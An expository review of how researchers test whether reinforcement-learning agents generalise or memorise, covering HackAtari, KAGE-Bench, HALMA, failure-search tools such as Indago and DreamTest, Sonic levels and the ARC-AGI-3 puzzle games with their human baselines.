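When an agent scores lower in a changed environment, the change may simply have made the task harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by making games easier. They released HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari alters values in the console's memory while a game runs.

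In *Pong*, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The "lazy enemy" variation freezes the opponent whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. The agent still sees the ball, and returning it is no harder than before, so the variation tests whether the agent can play without relying on the opponent's movements. Researchers can also map which parts of the picture influence an agent's decisions, but in *Pong* those maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent look as if it is following the ball.

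The researchers tested six kinds of model-free agent: DQN, three newer variants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the agent in parallel. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions in most cases, then played the variations without further training. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores for two of these agents.

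| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent freezes | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| *Breakout*: all blocks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
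| *StarGunner*: flying enemies motionless | 29,288 | 4,244 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

Some of these drops are hard to attribute to greater difficulty. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the PPO agent got across far less often when the cars stood still. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs to rescue a baby kangaroo and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys and falling coconuts, both agents scored nothing. Blüml and colleagues say that agents in this game put fighting ahead of the rescue. But the table also includes cases where agents coped with a change or even benefited from it.

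To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers subtracted what random play would earn in each version:

change = [(new score − random score in new version) − (old score − random score in old version)] ÷ |old score − random score in old version|

Suppose an agent scores 110 in the original game, where random play earns 10, and 35 in the variation, where random play earns 15. Its advantage over random play has fallen from 100 to 20, a change of −80%. A change of −100% would mean the agent does no better than random play in the variation.

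On 15 selected variations, one per game, IMPALA's performance fell by more than 50% in 10 games, and the other algorithms generally did worse. IMPALA's average over a wider set of about 30 variations in 17 games was still above the expert human level. An agent can therefore show large drops and still have a high average score, particularly when it starts far above human level.

The researchers then recruited people online to play the same 15 games. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Performance rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two. It fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze changed.

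This is good evidence that most of the changes did not make the games harder for people, but it is a less fair comparison of how well people and agents learn. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People could also adapt during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. A fairer comparison would include people who replayed the original game instead of the variation, and would look separately at everyone's first few attempts.

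Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the full picture. Colour changes barely affected them. One agent, which saw only the outlines of objects as filled rectangles, scored 259 in ordinary *Breakout* and 256 with a red paddle and ball. But removing the monkeys and coconuts from *Kangaroo* cut its score from 8,425 to 0. The best of these designs, which makes its decisions with a tree of explicit rules, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Information about where objects are evidently helps, but an agent can still learn to depend on the wrong objects.

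### KAGE-Bench: when the score hides the failure

The kinds of variation available differ between Atari games, which makes it hard to compare the effects of, say, colour and lighting. Other benchmarks cover more visual changes but often mix them. RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark, includes walking, handling objects, navigation and driving, with changes to textures, lighting, viewpoints, layouts and robots' bodies. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a side-scrolling platform game with 93 adjustable settings and has 34 pairs of training and test versions. Within each pair, the physics and rewards stay the same and only the picture changes, usually in one visual setting.

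This design allows an exact statement about the cause of a drop. An agent that reacts only to the current picture chooses its action in two steps: the game draws a picture of the situation, and the policy picks an action from the picture. The chance of an action in a given situation is therefore:

P(action | situation) = sum over all pictures of P(action | picture) × P(picture | situation)

Suppose the agent is at the edge of a gap. It jumps with probability 0.95 against a black background and 0.20 against a purple one, although the gap is equally wide in both cases. If the game uses each background half the time, the agent jumps with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for agents of this type, any difference in performance between two visual settings comes entirely from such changes in the chance of each action.

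They trained PPO agents for 25 million steps, with ten runs for each pair. An episode counted as a success if the agent covered at least 490 units of distance; a perfect run covers about 500. The table shows averages for each type of change, with the fall in distance as a percentage of the distance covered in training.

| What changed | Success in training version | Success in test version | Fall in distance |
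|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 31% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters, such as brightness | 83% | 11% | 12% |

The distance figures alone would be misleading. With a new layout colour, agents travelled almost as far as before but finished far less often. Return, the total reward in an episode, can mislead in the same way because the game rewards progress and applies small penalties for jumping, standing still and taking time. An agent that gets stuck just before the end has already collected most of the reward for progress.

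In one pair, switching from one background image to another lowered the average return by 170 points and the success rate by about 10%. In another, changing the layout from cyan to red lowered the return by slightly less, 161 points, but cut the success rate by 63%. A researcher who looked only at return would think the two changes were about equally harmful.

Success rates can also mislead, because a policy that just holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds in 59% of episodes, even though its return is about −5,000, far below that of the trained agents. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading success, return and distance together.

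The benchmark also shows how much the choice of training versions matters. Agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19%. Agents trained on three background images lost none of their success rate on a fourth.

These figures probably understate the drops a user would see in practice. For each run, the researchers recorded the best result at any point in training, separately for the training and test versions, to measure how well an agent could do. But someone deploying an agent has to choose the network from one point in training without knowing which will do best in the new setting.

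### Did the designer pick an unlucky cue?

A critic can object that designers choose which features to change, so an agent's result may depend on that choice as much as on its skill. In *Breakout*, the PPO agent would have passed a test that recoloured only the blocks and failed one that recoloured only the paddle and ball. The paddle and ball never turned red during training, so the agent was not rewarded for recognising them by anything other than their usual colours. It may have learned where the paddle should go but been unable to find it. On this view, the low score shows that the agent relied on a cue the test happened to change, and is weak evidence of how well it understood the game.

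The way designers pick their tests adds to this worry, because the size of an average drop depends partly on which tests they select. Packer and colleagues set their ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Cherepanov and colleagues first ran a broad trial with PPO, then selected some pairs with mild drops and some with severe ones. Designers also tend to vary what is easy to program. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 55 environments varied the starting situation, such as the layout, and 29 varied appearance, but only 19 varied the physics.

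Supporters can accept much of this and still defend the method, because a failed variation shows that the agent depends on a particular feature, which is what the designer set out to discover. It doesn't show that the agent understands nothing about the game. An agent that can't play with a red paddle has failed to understand the game in that respect, even if it has learned where to move.

Further variations can then narrow down the cause. The agent that saw only filled rectangles coped with the red paddle and ball, which suggests that recognising objects was the main obstacle for the ordinary PPO agent, although the two agents also had different amounts of training. The rectangle agent's collapse in *Kangaroo* can't be due to colour, since it doesn't see colour. Cherepanov and colleagues kept some easy variations in their benchmark to help researchers distinguish an agent that generalises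 badly from one that never learned the game. They also warn against treating their ranking of visual changes as universal, because other agents may have different weaknesses.

This defence is stronger when an agent fails than when it passes. An agent may pass every variation on a list because the designer never thought of the cue it relies on. Blüml and colleagues believe that an agent trained only on the original game has probably learned the intended task if it can solve enough variations, but they also warn that developers may start fitting agents to HackAtari's particular changes. A fixed list also gives every agent the same tests, regardless of what it encountered in training, whereas the HALMA benchmark builds each test from the agent's own record.

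## The case for tests built from the agent's own training record

A test can be new to one agent and familiar to another, depending on what each encountered in training. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes two agents trained to reach a reward in a room. The reward could be anywhere in the room for agent A, but was always in the southern quadrant for agent B. Both collected the reward almost every time in testing, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that both could find it anywhere. A reward in the north would be a new test for B but not for A, which had practised there.

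A dynamic test adapts to the agent automatically. The designer records what the agent experiences in training, then generates levels with combinations missing from that record. An agent can't have stored the right action for a combination it has never met. A new random level doesn't guarantee this, because its layout may be new while every situation in it is familiar. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2021) built a maze game around this idea in *HALMA*.

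### Three levels of generalisation

The game takes its name from Halma, a board game in which pieces jump over one another. Xie and colleagues imagine teaching a fast variant of it to a child who doesn't yet know numbers. The teacher only tells her whether a move is allowed and rewards her for reaching the other side. If she can soon solve positions she has never seen, she must have learned something about numbers, and the researchers divide what she has learned into three levels:

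- Perceptual generalisation means recognising new sights, such as a 5 in unfamiliar handwriting or a colour.
- Conceptual generalisation means applying a relation to new cases. *Humanlike Abstraction Learning Meets Affordance in Rapid Problem-Solving*, the project's web page, gives the example of a child who learns that 6 < 7 and 7 < 8 and then has to compare 6 with 8.
- Algorithmic generalisation means using these concepts to solve a new problem efficiently, for instance by knowing where to stop for information and how to plan a short route afterwards.

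Each level depends on the ones before it. An agent that misreads the digits can't compare them, so it will choose poor routes.

In HALMA, a designer can't test the conceptual level by keeping one number, such as 3, out of training, because the numbers are distances that shrink as the agent moves. An agent that sees a wall four squares to its left can take one step left and see the same wall three squares away. To keep the agent from seeing a 3, the designer would have to remove every larger distance as well.

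Pairs of numbers raise the same problem. Suppose the designer wants to keep an agent from seeing a crossing three squares away and a wall five squares away at the same time. An agent one square further back sees 4 and 6, then 3 and 5 after one step forward, so the designer would also have to withhold 4 with 6, 5 with 7, 6 with 8 and 7 with 9. But an agent that takes a longer step from 4 and 6 skips 3 and 5. Two agents trained on the same mazes can therefore have different gaps in their experience, which the designer can only find after training.

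### Hidden mazes and coloured digits

The agent moves through a maze of up to ten by ten squares, which it sees only as a panel of up to ten coloured digits. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and are scattered at random positions and in random sizes. Red, orange, yellow and green digits show how far the agent can go left, up, right and down before a wall stops it, and how far away the nearest crossing or T-junction is in each direction. Four other colours give the distance and direction to the goal. Zeros don't appear, so a panel without a red digit means there is a wall directly to the left.

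If there is a crossing on the way to a wall, two digits have the same colour. For example, an orange 3 and an orange 5 mean a crossing three squares up and a wall five squares up. Only their values distinguish them, so the agent has to learn that the smaller digit marks the crossing. It needs to stop there because the panel at a crossing also contains a circle, triangle, square or pentagon that indicates the correct way to go. An agent that goes all five squares misses this hint and may end up in a dead end.

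For each move, the agent picks a direction and up to five steps of 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares, which the game carries out as one jump. Moving five squares up as 2 + 3 or as 2 + 1 + 2 has the same result. The agent sees only the panel at the square where it lands. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it was and loses 5 points. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each square of progress towards it earns 1.

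The agent gets up to ten attempts at each maze, which the paper calls trials. A trial can last up to 200 moves, and all the trials in a maze can last up to 500 moves in total. A perfect player, called the oracle, uses the first trial to explore, stopping at every crossing to read the hint. In later trials it remembers the route and combines consecutive moves in the same direction. Suppose a crossing is three squares to the left, a wall is five squares to the left, and the hint at the crossing points left. The oracle moves three squares and then two in the first trial, and all five at once in the second.

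A memorising agent could do well in this game using a table of digit pairs, with entries such as "orange 3 and orange 5: move three up". The digits 1 to 9 form only 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2), or 144 counting the four directions separately. The table would therefore cover most of the pairs in a new random maze, even if the agent had never seen the layout. If the agent has never seen a pair, the table has no entry for it, and the agent has to understand "smaller than" or guess.

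### Paths first, dead ends afterwards

A common way to generate a maze is to lay out the corridors first and then choose a start and a goal. In HALMA, this would sometimes leave even the oracle unable to tell where to go. Xie and colleagues give the example of a corner from which the goal is three squares to the left and nine up. Both directions are open, but only up leads to the goal, and the agent gets no hint because hints appear only at crossings. This happens on C-shaped routes, where the agent first has to move away from the goal, so the corridor behind it seems to lead toward the goal.

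HALMA's generator avoids the problem by working in the opposite order:

1. It chooses a start and a goal, and draws a path between them on which every step brings the agent one square closer to the goal.
2. It adds side branches that lead nowhere.
3. It places a hint at every crossing and T-junction.

Going back along such a path always takes the agent further from the goal, so only one open direction at a plain corner leads closer. At a crossing, the hint shows which direction to take.

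For a path that spans m columns and n rows, the number of possible routes is:

routes = C(m + n − 2, n − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four columns and three rows, the agent makes five steps, two of them vertical, so there are C(5, 2) = 10 routes. The paper's total of 738,980 paths covers all sizes up to ten by ten and all four diagonal directions, with each straight path counted once. The standard training set has 100 mazes, less than 0.02% of that number. Xie and colleagues call this limited exposure and argue that an agent that understands the game should need no more.

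Low test scores are harder to interpret because the generator gives dead ends an average depth of 5 in test mazes, compared with 2 in training mazes. Xie and colleagues deepened them to find out whether agents had understood the hints, but this also makes a wrong turn waste more steps in the test, even where the digits are familiar. Mazes with dead ends as deep as those in the test, but only familiar digit pairs, would show how much of a drop comes from the new pairs.

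### From training record to test maze

During training, a program saves every transition: the panel before a move, the move itself and the panel after it. When training ends, the program searches these transitions for pairs of digits. In the notation used here, ⟨3, 5 | up⟩ means that the agent has evidence about 3 and 5 in the upward direction. The evidence can take three forms:

- The agent saw both digits in the same colour on one panel. The program puts the pair in a list called KB-S, where KB stands for "knowledge base" and S for semantics, or what the digits mean.
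- One digit turned into the other after a move. If a red 5 became a red 3 when the agent moved two squares left, the program puts ⟨3, 5 | left⟩ in a second list, KB-AC. A stands for affordance, which is what the agent can do in a situation, and C for causality, which is what a move changes.
- A digit disappeared because the agent covered the whole distance. If an orange 5 vanished after a move of 2 + 3 up, the agent has evidence that 5 equals that move. Two such entries, one for 3 and one for 5, also allow a comparison.

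The program then looks for pairs that are missing from the lists but could be worked out from them by the agent. For each pair, it builds a stretch of maze, using the smaller digit as the distance to a crossing and the larger as the distance to a wall. It joins several stretches into a complete maze. The researchers ran each test on 150 mazes and repeated it with three random seeds. They trained each type of agent five times and reported the best result, so the published scores are somewhat higher than a typical run's.

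Another version gives the agent the digits, colours and hints directly instead of as a picture, so misreading the handwriting can't be why it fails.

### Semantic, affordance and analogy tests

The program sorts test mazes by what the agent has to infer. A semantic test uses a pair that the agent has seen in one direction but not in another. Suppose it has seen an orange 3 with an orange 5, but never a green 3 with a green 5. The test maze has a crossing three squares down and a wall five squares down, and an agent that understands the colours and digits should move three squares down. For digits d₁ and d₂ and a test direction t, the condition is:

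⟨d₁, d₂ | t⟩ ∉ KB-S, and ⟨d₁, d₂ | x⟩ ∈ KB-S for some direction x

Another version of the semantic test keeps the orange 3 and 5 and changes the rest of the panel, for example by adding a green 4 that the agent never saw with them. The formula doesn't cover this version, because the pair is already in KB-S.

In an affordance test, the agent has never seen the two digits together in one colour, in any direction, but it has moved in a way that links them. Suppose a red 5 became a red 3 when it moved two squares left. It could work out that 5 = 3 + 2, and therefore that 3 is smaller. The test maze has a crossing three squares to the left and a wall five squares to the left. The condition is:

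⟨d₁, d₂ | x⟩ ∉ KB-S for every direction x, and either ⟨d₁, d₂ | x⟩ ∈ KB-AC for some x, or KB-AC contains a move equal to d₁ and a move equal to d₂

Some affordance tests also change the direction, so that the agent learns about 3 and 5 while moving up and has to use them while moving left.

An analogy test requires a chain of two comparisons. Suppose the agent has evidence about 3 and 4 and about 4 and 5, but none about 3 and 5. It also has evidence about all three pairs of another set, such as 6 and 7, 7 and 8, and 6 and 8. From the complete set it could learn that such comparisons chain together, and then apply the pattern to 3 and 5. An appendix to *HALMA* has the same example with the two sets swapped. If K stands for the list of pairs the agent can draw on, the condition is:

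⟨d₁, d₃ | x⟩ ∉ K for every x; K contains d₁ with d₂ and d₂ with d₃; and K contains all three pairs of some other set of digits

The paper is inconsistent about K. Its formula defines K as the pairs that the semantic and affordance tests cover, which the agent has not met in that form, but its examples describe K as what the agent has already learned. Under the formula's definition, an agent could fail an analogy test because it never worked out that 3 < 4, so a poor score would be weak evidence that it can't chain comparisons. Researchers would have to check the agent's scores on the semantic and affordance tests before drawing a conclusion.

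### Valid moves, goals reached and efficiency

Xie and colleagues measure performance in three ways, averaged over mazes:

valid moves = moves that no wall blocked ÷ all moves

goals reached = trials that ended at the goal ÷ number of trials

efficiency = average over trials of (oracle's moves ÷ agent's moves)

The share of valid moves is meant to show whether the agent understands what the digits allow. The share of goals reached is meant to show whether it can use that knowledge to explore. An agent that reaches the goal in eight of ten trials scores 80%. Efficiency is meant to show whether the agent has found the best strategy. If the oracle needs six moves and the agent takes twelve, that trial has an efficiency of 50%.

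The share of goals reached is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. A policy that follows the hints but always moves one square at a time would land on every crossing, see every hint and reach every goal without comparing two digits. On a path of 15 squares that the oracle finishes in five moves, it would score 100% for both valid moves and goals reached, and 33% for efficiency. An agent also has up to 200 moves per trial, so it can take a wrong turn and still find its way back.

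Efficiency depends more on comparing digits than on memory, but it depends on both. The oracle moves faster in later trials because it remembers the route from the first one. An agent that reacts only to the current panel can't tell whether it has been in the maze before, so to be sure of the way it has to stop at every crossing in every trial, even if it understands the digits perfectly. Low efficiency could therefore mean that the agent doesn't understand the digits or that it can't remember the maze.

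*Inspecting Generalization of Reinforced Learners* (Ma, 2020), a master's thesis on the same benchmark, reports the share of invalid rather than valid moves, so 63% valid moves in *HALMA* appear as 37% invalid moves in the thesis. The thesis lists *HALMA* as a submission to the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, and a co-author's web page lists it as a paper at one of that conference's workshops.

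### Does meeting a pair mean understanding it?

The method depends on the training record being a good guide to what the agent has learned, and the paper gives two different rules for reading it. In the main text, a comparison counts as understood if the agent made valid decisions that relied on it. The program ignores cases that came up only a few times, since the agent may have been moving at random. In the appendix, it is enough that both digits appeared on the same panel.

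The difference matters for an agent that sees an orange 3 and an orange 5, ignores them and moves down. The appendix's rule counts this agent as knowing that 3 < 5. The program could then give it a semantic test with a green 3 and 5. If the agent failed, it would seem unable to transfer its knowledge to a new colour, when in fact it had never learned that 3 < 5. Having seen the two numbers together would also exclude the pair from the affordance tests, which only use pairs the agent has never seen together.

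The main text's rule also has weaknesses. A valid move is weak evidence of understanding, because moving one square is valid whether the wall is three squares away or five. And if the program ignores pairs that came up only a few times in training, some of the pairs it counts as new will have appeared there.

Researchers could first check the record by testing the agent on each pair it supposedly knows, in mazes it has not seen. If it handles an orange 3 and 5 well but fails with a green 3 and 5, the change of colour is a plausible explanation. Xie and colleagues report scores on the training mazes, but these are averages over all pairs, and an agent may do well in a training maze because it remembers the maze.

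A record can also be out of date, because the agent keeps changing while it trains. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for an agent that parks a simulated car. They took 4,547 starting situations from its training record and ran them again with the finished agent. The result changed in 91 cases (2%), with 71 failures becoming successes and 20 successes becoming failures. Changes were rare overall because the agent nearly always succeeded, but about 60% of the recorded failures became successes. The 20 lost successes are more worrying for HALMA, because they suggest that an agent can lose an ability it showed in training.

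### When the pairs run out

There are only 36 possible pairs of digits, so the 100 training mazes can contain most of them, even though those mazes are a tiny share of all possible mazes. That can leave few pairs for testing, and the program reduces the supply further by never using the same pair in two types of test. As a result, some tests in the published results are empty. An agent that combined a Transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with a memory had no pairs left for two of the four affordance tests, and an agent that saw images had none left for the analogy test.

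Agents therefore take different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. An agent that explored widely may have only a few unusual pairs left, while one that explored little may get many easy ones. If only one or two pairs remain, all 150 mazes in a test could depend on them, and the result would be weak evidence about comparisons in general. Researchers could compare agents on pairs that none of them had encountered, but even fewer pairs would remain.

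The pairs that remain unmet are also unlikely to be typical. An agent that walks down a nine-square corridor one square at a time sees every digit from 9 to 1, while a shorter corridor shows it only the smaller digits. In the training panels, the digit 1 therefore appears more than 4,000 times and the digit 9 fewer than 100. Unmet pairs will tend to contain large digits, and an agent may fail on 6 and 9 because it has rarely seen a 9. A fair comparison would use familiar pairs with equally rare digits.

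Larger mazes would ease the shortage of new pairs. Xie and colleagues note that the game could in principle use all the natural numbers. Distances up to 30 would give 435 pairs instead of 36. That would leave enough new pairs for every type of test, though it would not settle whether the agent understood the pairs in its record.

### Searching the training record for failures

Software-testing researchers also build tests from training records, but they aim to find situations where the agent fails. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, argue that random testing is inefficient for this because a well-trained agent passes nearly all the tests, and each one takes time to run in a simulator. Their tool, Indago, uses the record to choose which tests to run.

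In the parking task, a starting situation consists of the car's position and heading, the target space and the spaces that other cars occupy. Indago trains a small network to predict failure, using every starting situation from the agent's training and whether the agent succeeded in it. It then changes situations step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure, concentrating on the features that affect the prediction most. It might turn the car around or put another car next to the target. Indago then runs the trained agent in the simulator on only the situations with the highest predicted chance of failure.

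Biagiola and Tonella tested Indago on the parking task, a walking humanoid robot and a self-driving car. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many random situations and picked those with the highest predicted chance of failure. The agents' behaviour in these failures was also 74% more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extended Indago by making the search favour situations that differ from one another as well as those likely to cause failure.

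DreamTest, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, uses more of the record. Indago learns only from the starting situation and the final result, whereas DreamTest learns from every step in between. It trains a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including what the agent will do. To judge a new situation, it plays out several imagined episodes and combines the predictions:

failure score = average over imagined episodes of [sum over steps of P(episode ends at this step) × predicted failure at this step]

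Suppose an imagined episode has an even chance of ending at step 10 or step 11, with a predicted failure of 0.2 at step 10 and 0.6 at step 11. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions of DreamTest found more new failures than the strongest alternative: 29% more in parking, 22% with a humanoid robot and 79% in driving. Xu and colleagues counted only new failures because a search that starts from recorded failures can return one it was given.

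These tools serve a different purpose from HALMA. Indago's situations obey the same constraints as the training situations, so the agent may have practised something very similar. A failure shows the developer a weak spot, but not whether the agent had memorised its training levels or found that situation hard for some other reason. The failure rate is also a poor measure of ordinary performance, because the search looks for the worst cases. HALMA's designers choose test mazes because they contain something the agent has not met, whether or not it is likely to fail. The two approaches could be combined by having the HALMA program rerun recorded situations with the finished agent, as Xu and colleagues did, before it determines what the agent knows.

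### Testing without a record

An evaluator may have no training record to work from. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out that companies may offer agents as a service or keep training details private. They shared one of HALMA's main concerns, that an agent's own choices determine what it experiences in training, so the usual split into training and test data can mislead. They therefore tested agents in situations that no agent could have met.

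Witty and colleagues divide situations into three groups. On-policy situations come up when the trained agent plays normally. Off-policy situations come up only if the agent plays differently, so it may have passed through them earlier in training. Unreachable situations can't come up from the normal starting point, although the game's rules still apply to them. An agent with a large enough table could in principle store the right action for every situation in the first two groups, so they regard the unreachable ones as the real test of generalisation.

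Witty and colleagues use the example of *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of lines, avoids enemies and earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time. They built an editable copy of the game and started an agent with one segment already filled in. This can't happen in normal play, but it brings the level slightly closer to completion. The agent's reward fell to about a tenth of what it earned from the usual start.

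They also compare the reward that the agent's network predicts from a situation with the reward the agent then earns:

value estimate error = predicted reward − reward earned

If the network predicts 80 points and the agent earns 10, the error is 70. Measuring this error helps when a new situation may simply be harder, because an agent that earns little from a hopeless position has a small error if its network also predicted little.

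Unreachable situations are certain to be new, and the evaluator needs only an editable copy of the game to produce them. But the agent would never face them in normal play, so a developer may care less about failures there. HALMA's unmet pairs can come up in any ordinary maze, but the designer needs the full training record to find them and has to trust that record. Both methods keep the rules the agent trained on. A designer who has no record can also change the rules.

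## The case for unfamiliar rules met for the first time

Suppose the five-by-five maze looks the same, but the reward now comes from visiting all four corners instead of taking the key. The key-seeking policy, which did well on new layouts, would walk to the key, earn nothing and do the same in the next episode. A person would probably try something else after a few attempts.

Some benchmark designers conclude that new layouts under familiar rules are too easy a test, because an agent can learn the rules in training and then only has to apply them. They want agents to discover the rules and the goal during play, and they measure how much play this takes. The result shows how well an agent learns during the test, whereas results on new levels with familiar rules mostly show what it learned in training. An agent can therefore fail a test with unfamiliar rules without having memorised anything.

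### Sonic: practice on the test levels

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) took an early step in this direction by letting agents keep learning during the test. It used 58 levels from three similar *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps through obstacle courses, and held out 11 of them. The held-out levels mostly contained objects and artwork from the training levels in new arrangements.

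Each agent played each test level for 1 million timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, and could not carry anything over from one test level to the next. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points plus up to 1,000 for speed, and getting part of the way earned a share of the 9,000. The score was the average over all episodes in those 18 hours, so a slow learner's early failures lowered its score.

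| Player | Earlier practice on the training levels | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 |
| JERK (a script) | None | 1,904 |
| Rainbow (an improved DQN) | None | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |

Practice on the training levels doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned there helped in the new levels. The people still scored more than twice as high as the trained PPO agent, with only an hour on each test level.

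JERK's result points to a weakness in the design, because the script never looks at the screen. Like the Brute in Atari games, it tries moves and replays the sequences that scored highest. It beat PPO agents that started from scratch, even though the game randomly delayed some actions. Eighteen hours on one level is long enough to memorise a good part of it, so a test that allows learning also allows memorising unless the designer limits the practice or keeps changing the task. The rules and goal of the Sonic levels also stayed much the same, so agents with earlier practice had little to discover except the layout.

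### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run AI competitions, went much further with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two earlier versions used static puzzles, and the foundation believes AI developers partly overcame these by training on huge numbers of similar tasks. In 2019, Chollet had proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the new games measure this by counting actions.

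The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Apart from short animations after a move, the grid changes only when the agent acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The standard prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. The only clear sign of success is that the next level appears.

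The designers also removed other hints by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and by using four-character codes as the games' public names. Players need only a few basic ideas, which the designers call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can rotate or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

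Every ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes this progression in the preview version of a game called ls20. In the first level, the player changes the shape of a key to open an exit. The second level adds objects that refill a limited supply of moves, and the third also requires the key to be the right colour. By the last level, the player can see only part of the map. A player who works out how the key changes can use that knowledge throughout the game, whereas memorised moves from level 1 are no help in level 2.

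The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wanted its difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception, but they may not have fully separated the two. *DiG-bench* (2026) introduces five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of the text versions. This suggests that part of the difficulty of the originals lies in making sense of a grid. The comparison is rough because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and the text versions could not copy them exactly.

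### Keeping out memorised solutions

The foundation set up its own game studio, whose developers designed each game by hand. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, labelled "semi-private", to test models that run on other companies' servers, where there is a small risk of a leak. It reserves the other 55 for its competition and shares them with very few partners.

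Unlike the designer of a random-split test, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. They cover a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap. They are also much harder, so a lower score on them could come from either the unfamiliar rules or the extra difficulty.

To check that two games are really different, the designers compare programs that solve them. If one program can solve both games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together, the games are probably too similar. In symbols, with L for a program's length, games A and B fail the check if:

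L(one program for both) ≤ 0.5 × [L(program for A) + L(program for B)]

The check is more lenient than it sounds. A program that solves both games also solves each of them alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. Suppose the shortest program for each game has 500 lines, 450 of them shared. One program for both would need 550 lines (450 shared, plus 50 for each game), which is 45% shorter than the 1,000 lines of two separate programs. The games would pass, although they share 90% of their logic. They would fail only if a single 500-line program could solve both. In practice, programs are often longer than necessary, so combining them can remove more lines, and the check may catch more than near-copies.

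The designers also guard against lucky wins. In one check, a program playing at random should not beat any level within 50,000 steps. In another, it should not beat any level after the first within 1 million steps. If each attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps make 10,000 attempts. If none of them beats a given level, then with 95% confidence the chance that a single random attempt would beat it is less than about 3 in 10,000.

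Another program maps the level as a graph, with a node for each game state and an arrow for each action, and uses the graph to estimate the chance of winning by random play. The designers set the limit for this chance at 1 in 10,000. The first level of ls20 is well above it, at 1 in 355, but the designers accept occasional lucky wins on introductory levels.

Passing these checks does not rule out systematic search, which is far more effective than random play. After testing six early games, ARC Prize admitted in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that some were "too friendly to random search". Rudakov and colleagues then ran a search program on those games. Without any learning, it divides the picture into patches of one colour, clicks first on those that look like buttons, and keeps a map of the states it has reached so it can head for the nearest untried action. In eight-hour runs it cleared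 a median of 30 of the 52 levels. The main defence against such programs is the scoring, which counts every action against them. StochasticGoose, the winner of the preview competition, cleared 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level.

### Setting the human baseline

The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they played unfamiliar games for 90 minutes. They received no instructions for the individual games, and each person could attempt each game only once. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

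The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" in the sense that at least one person solved each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

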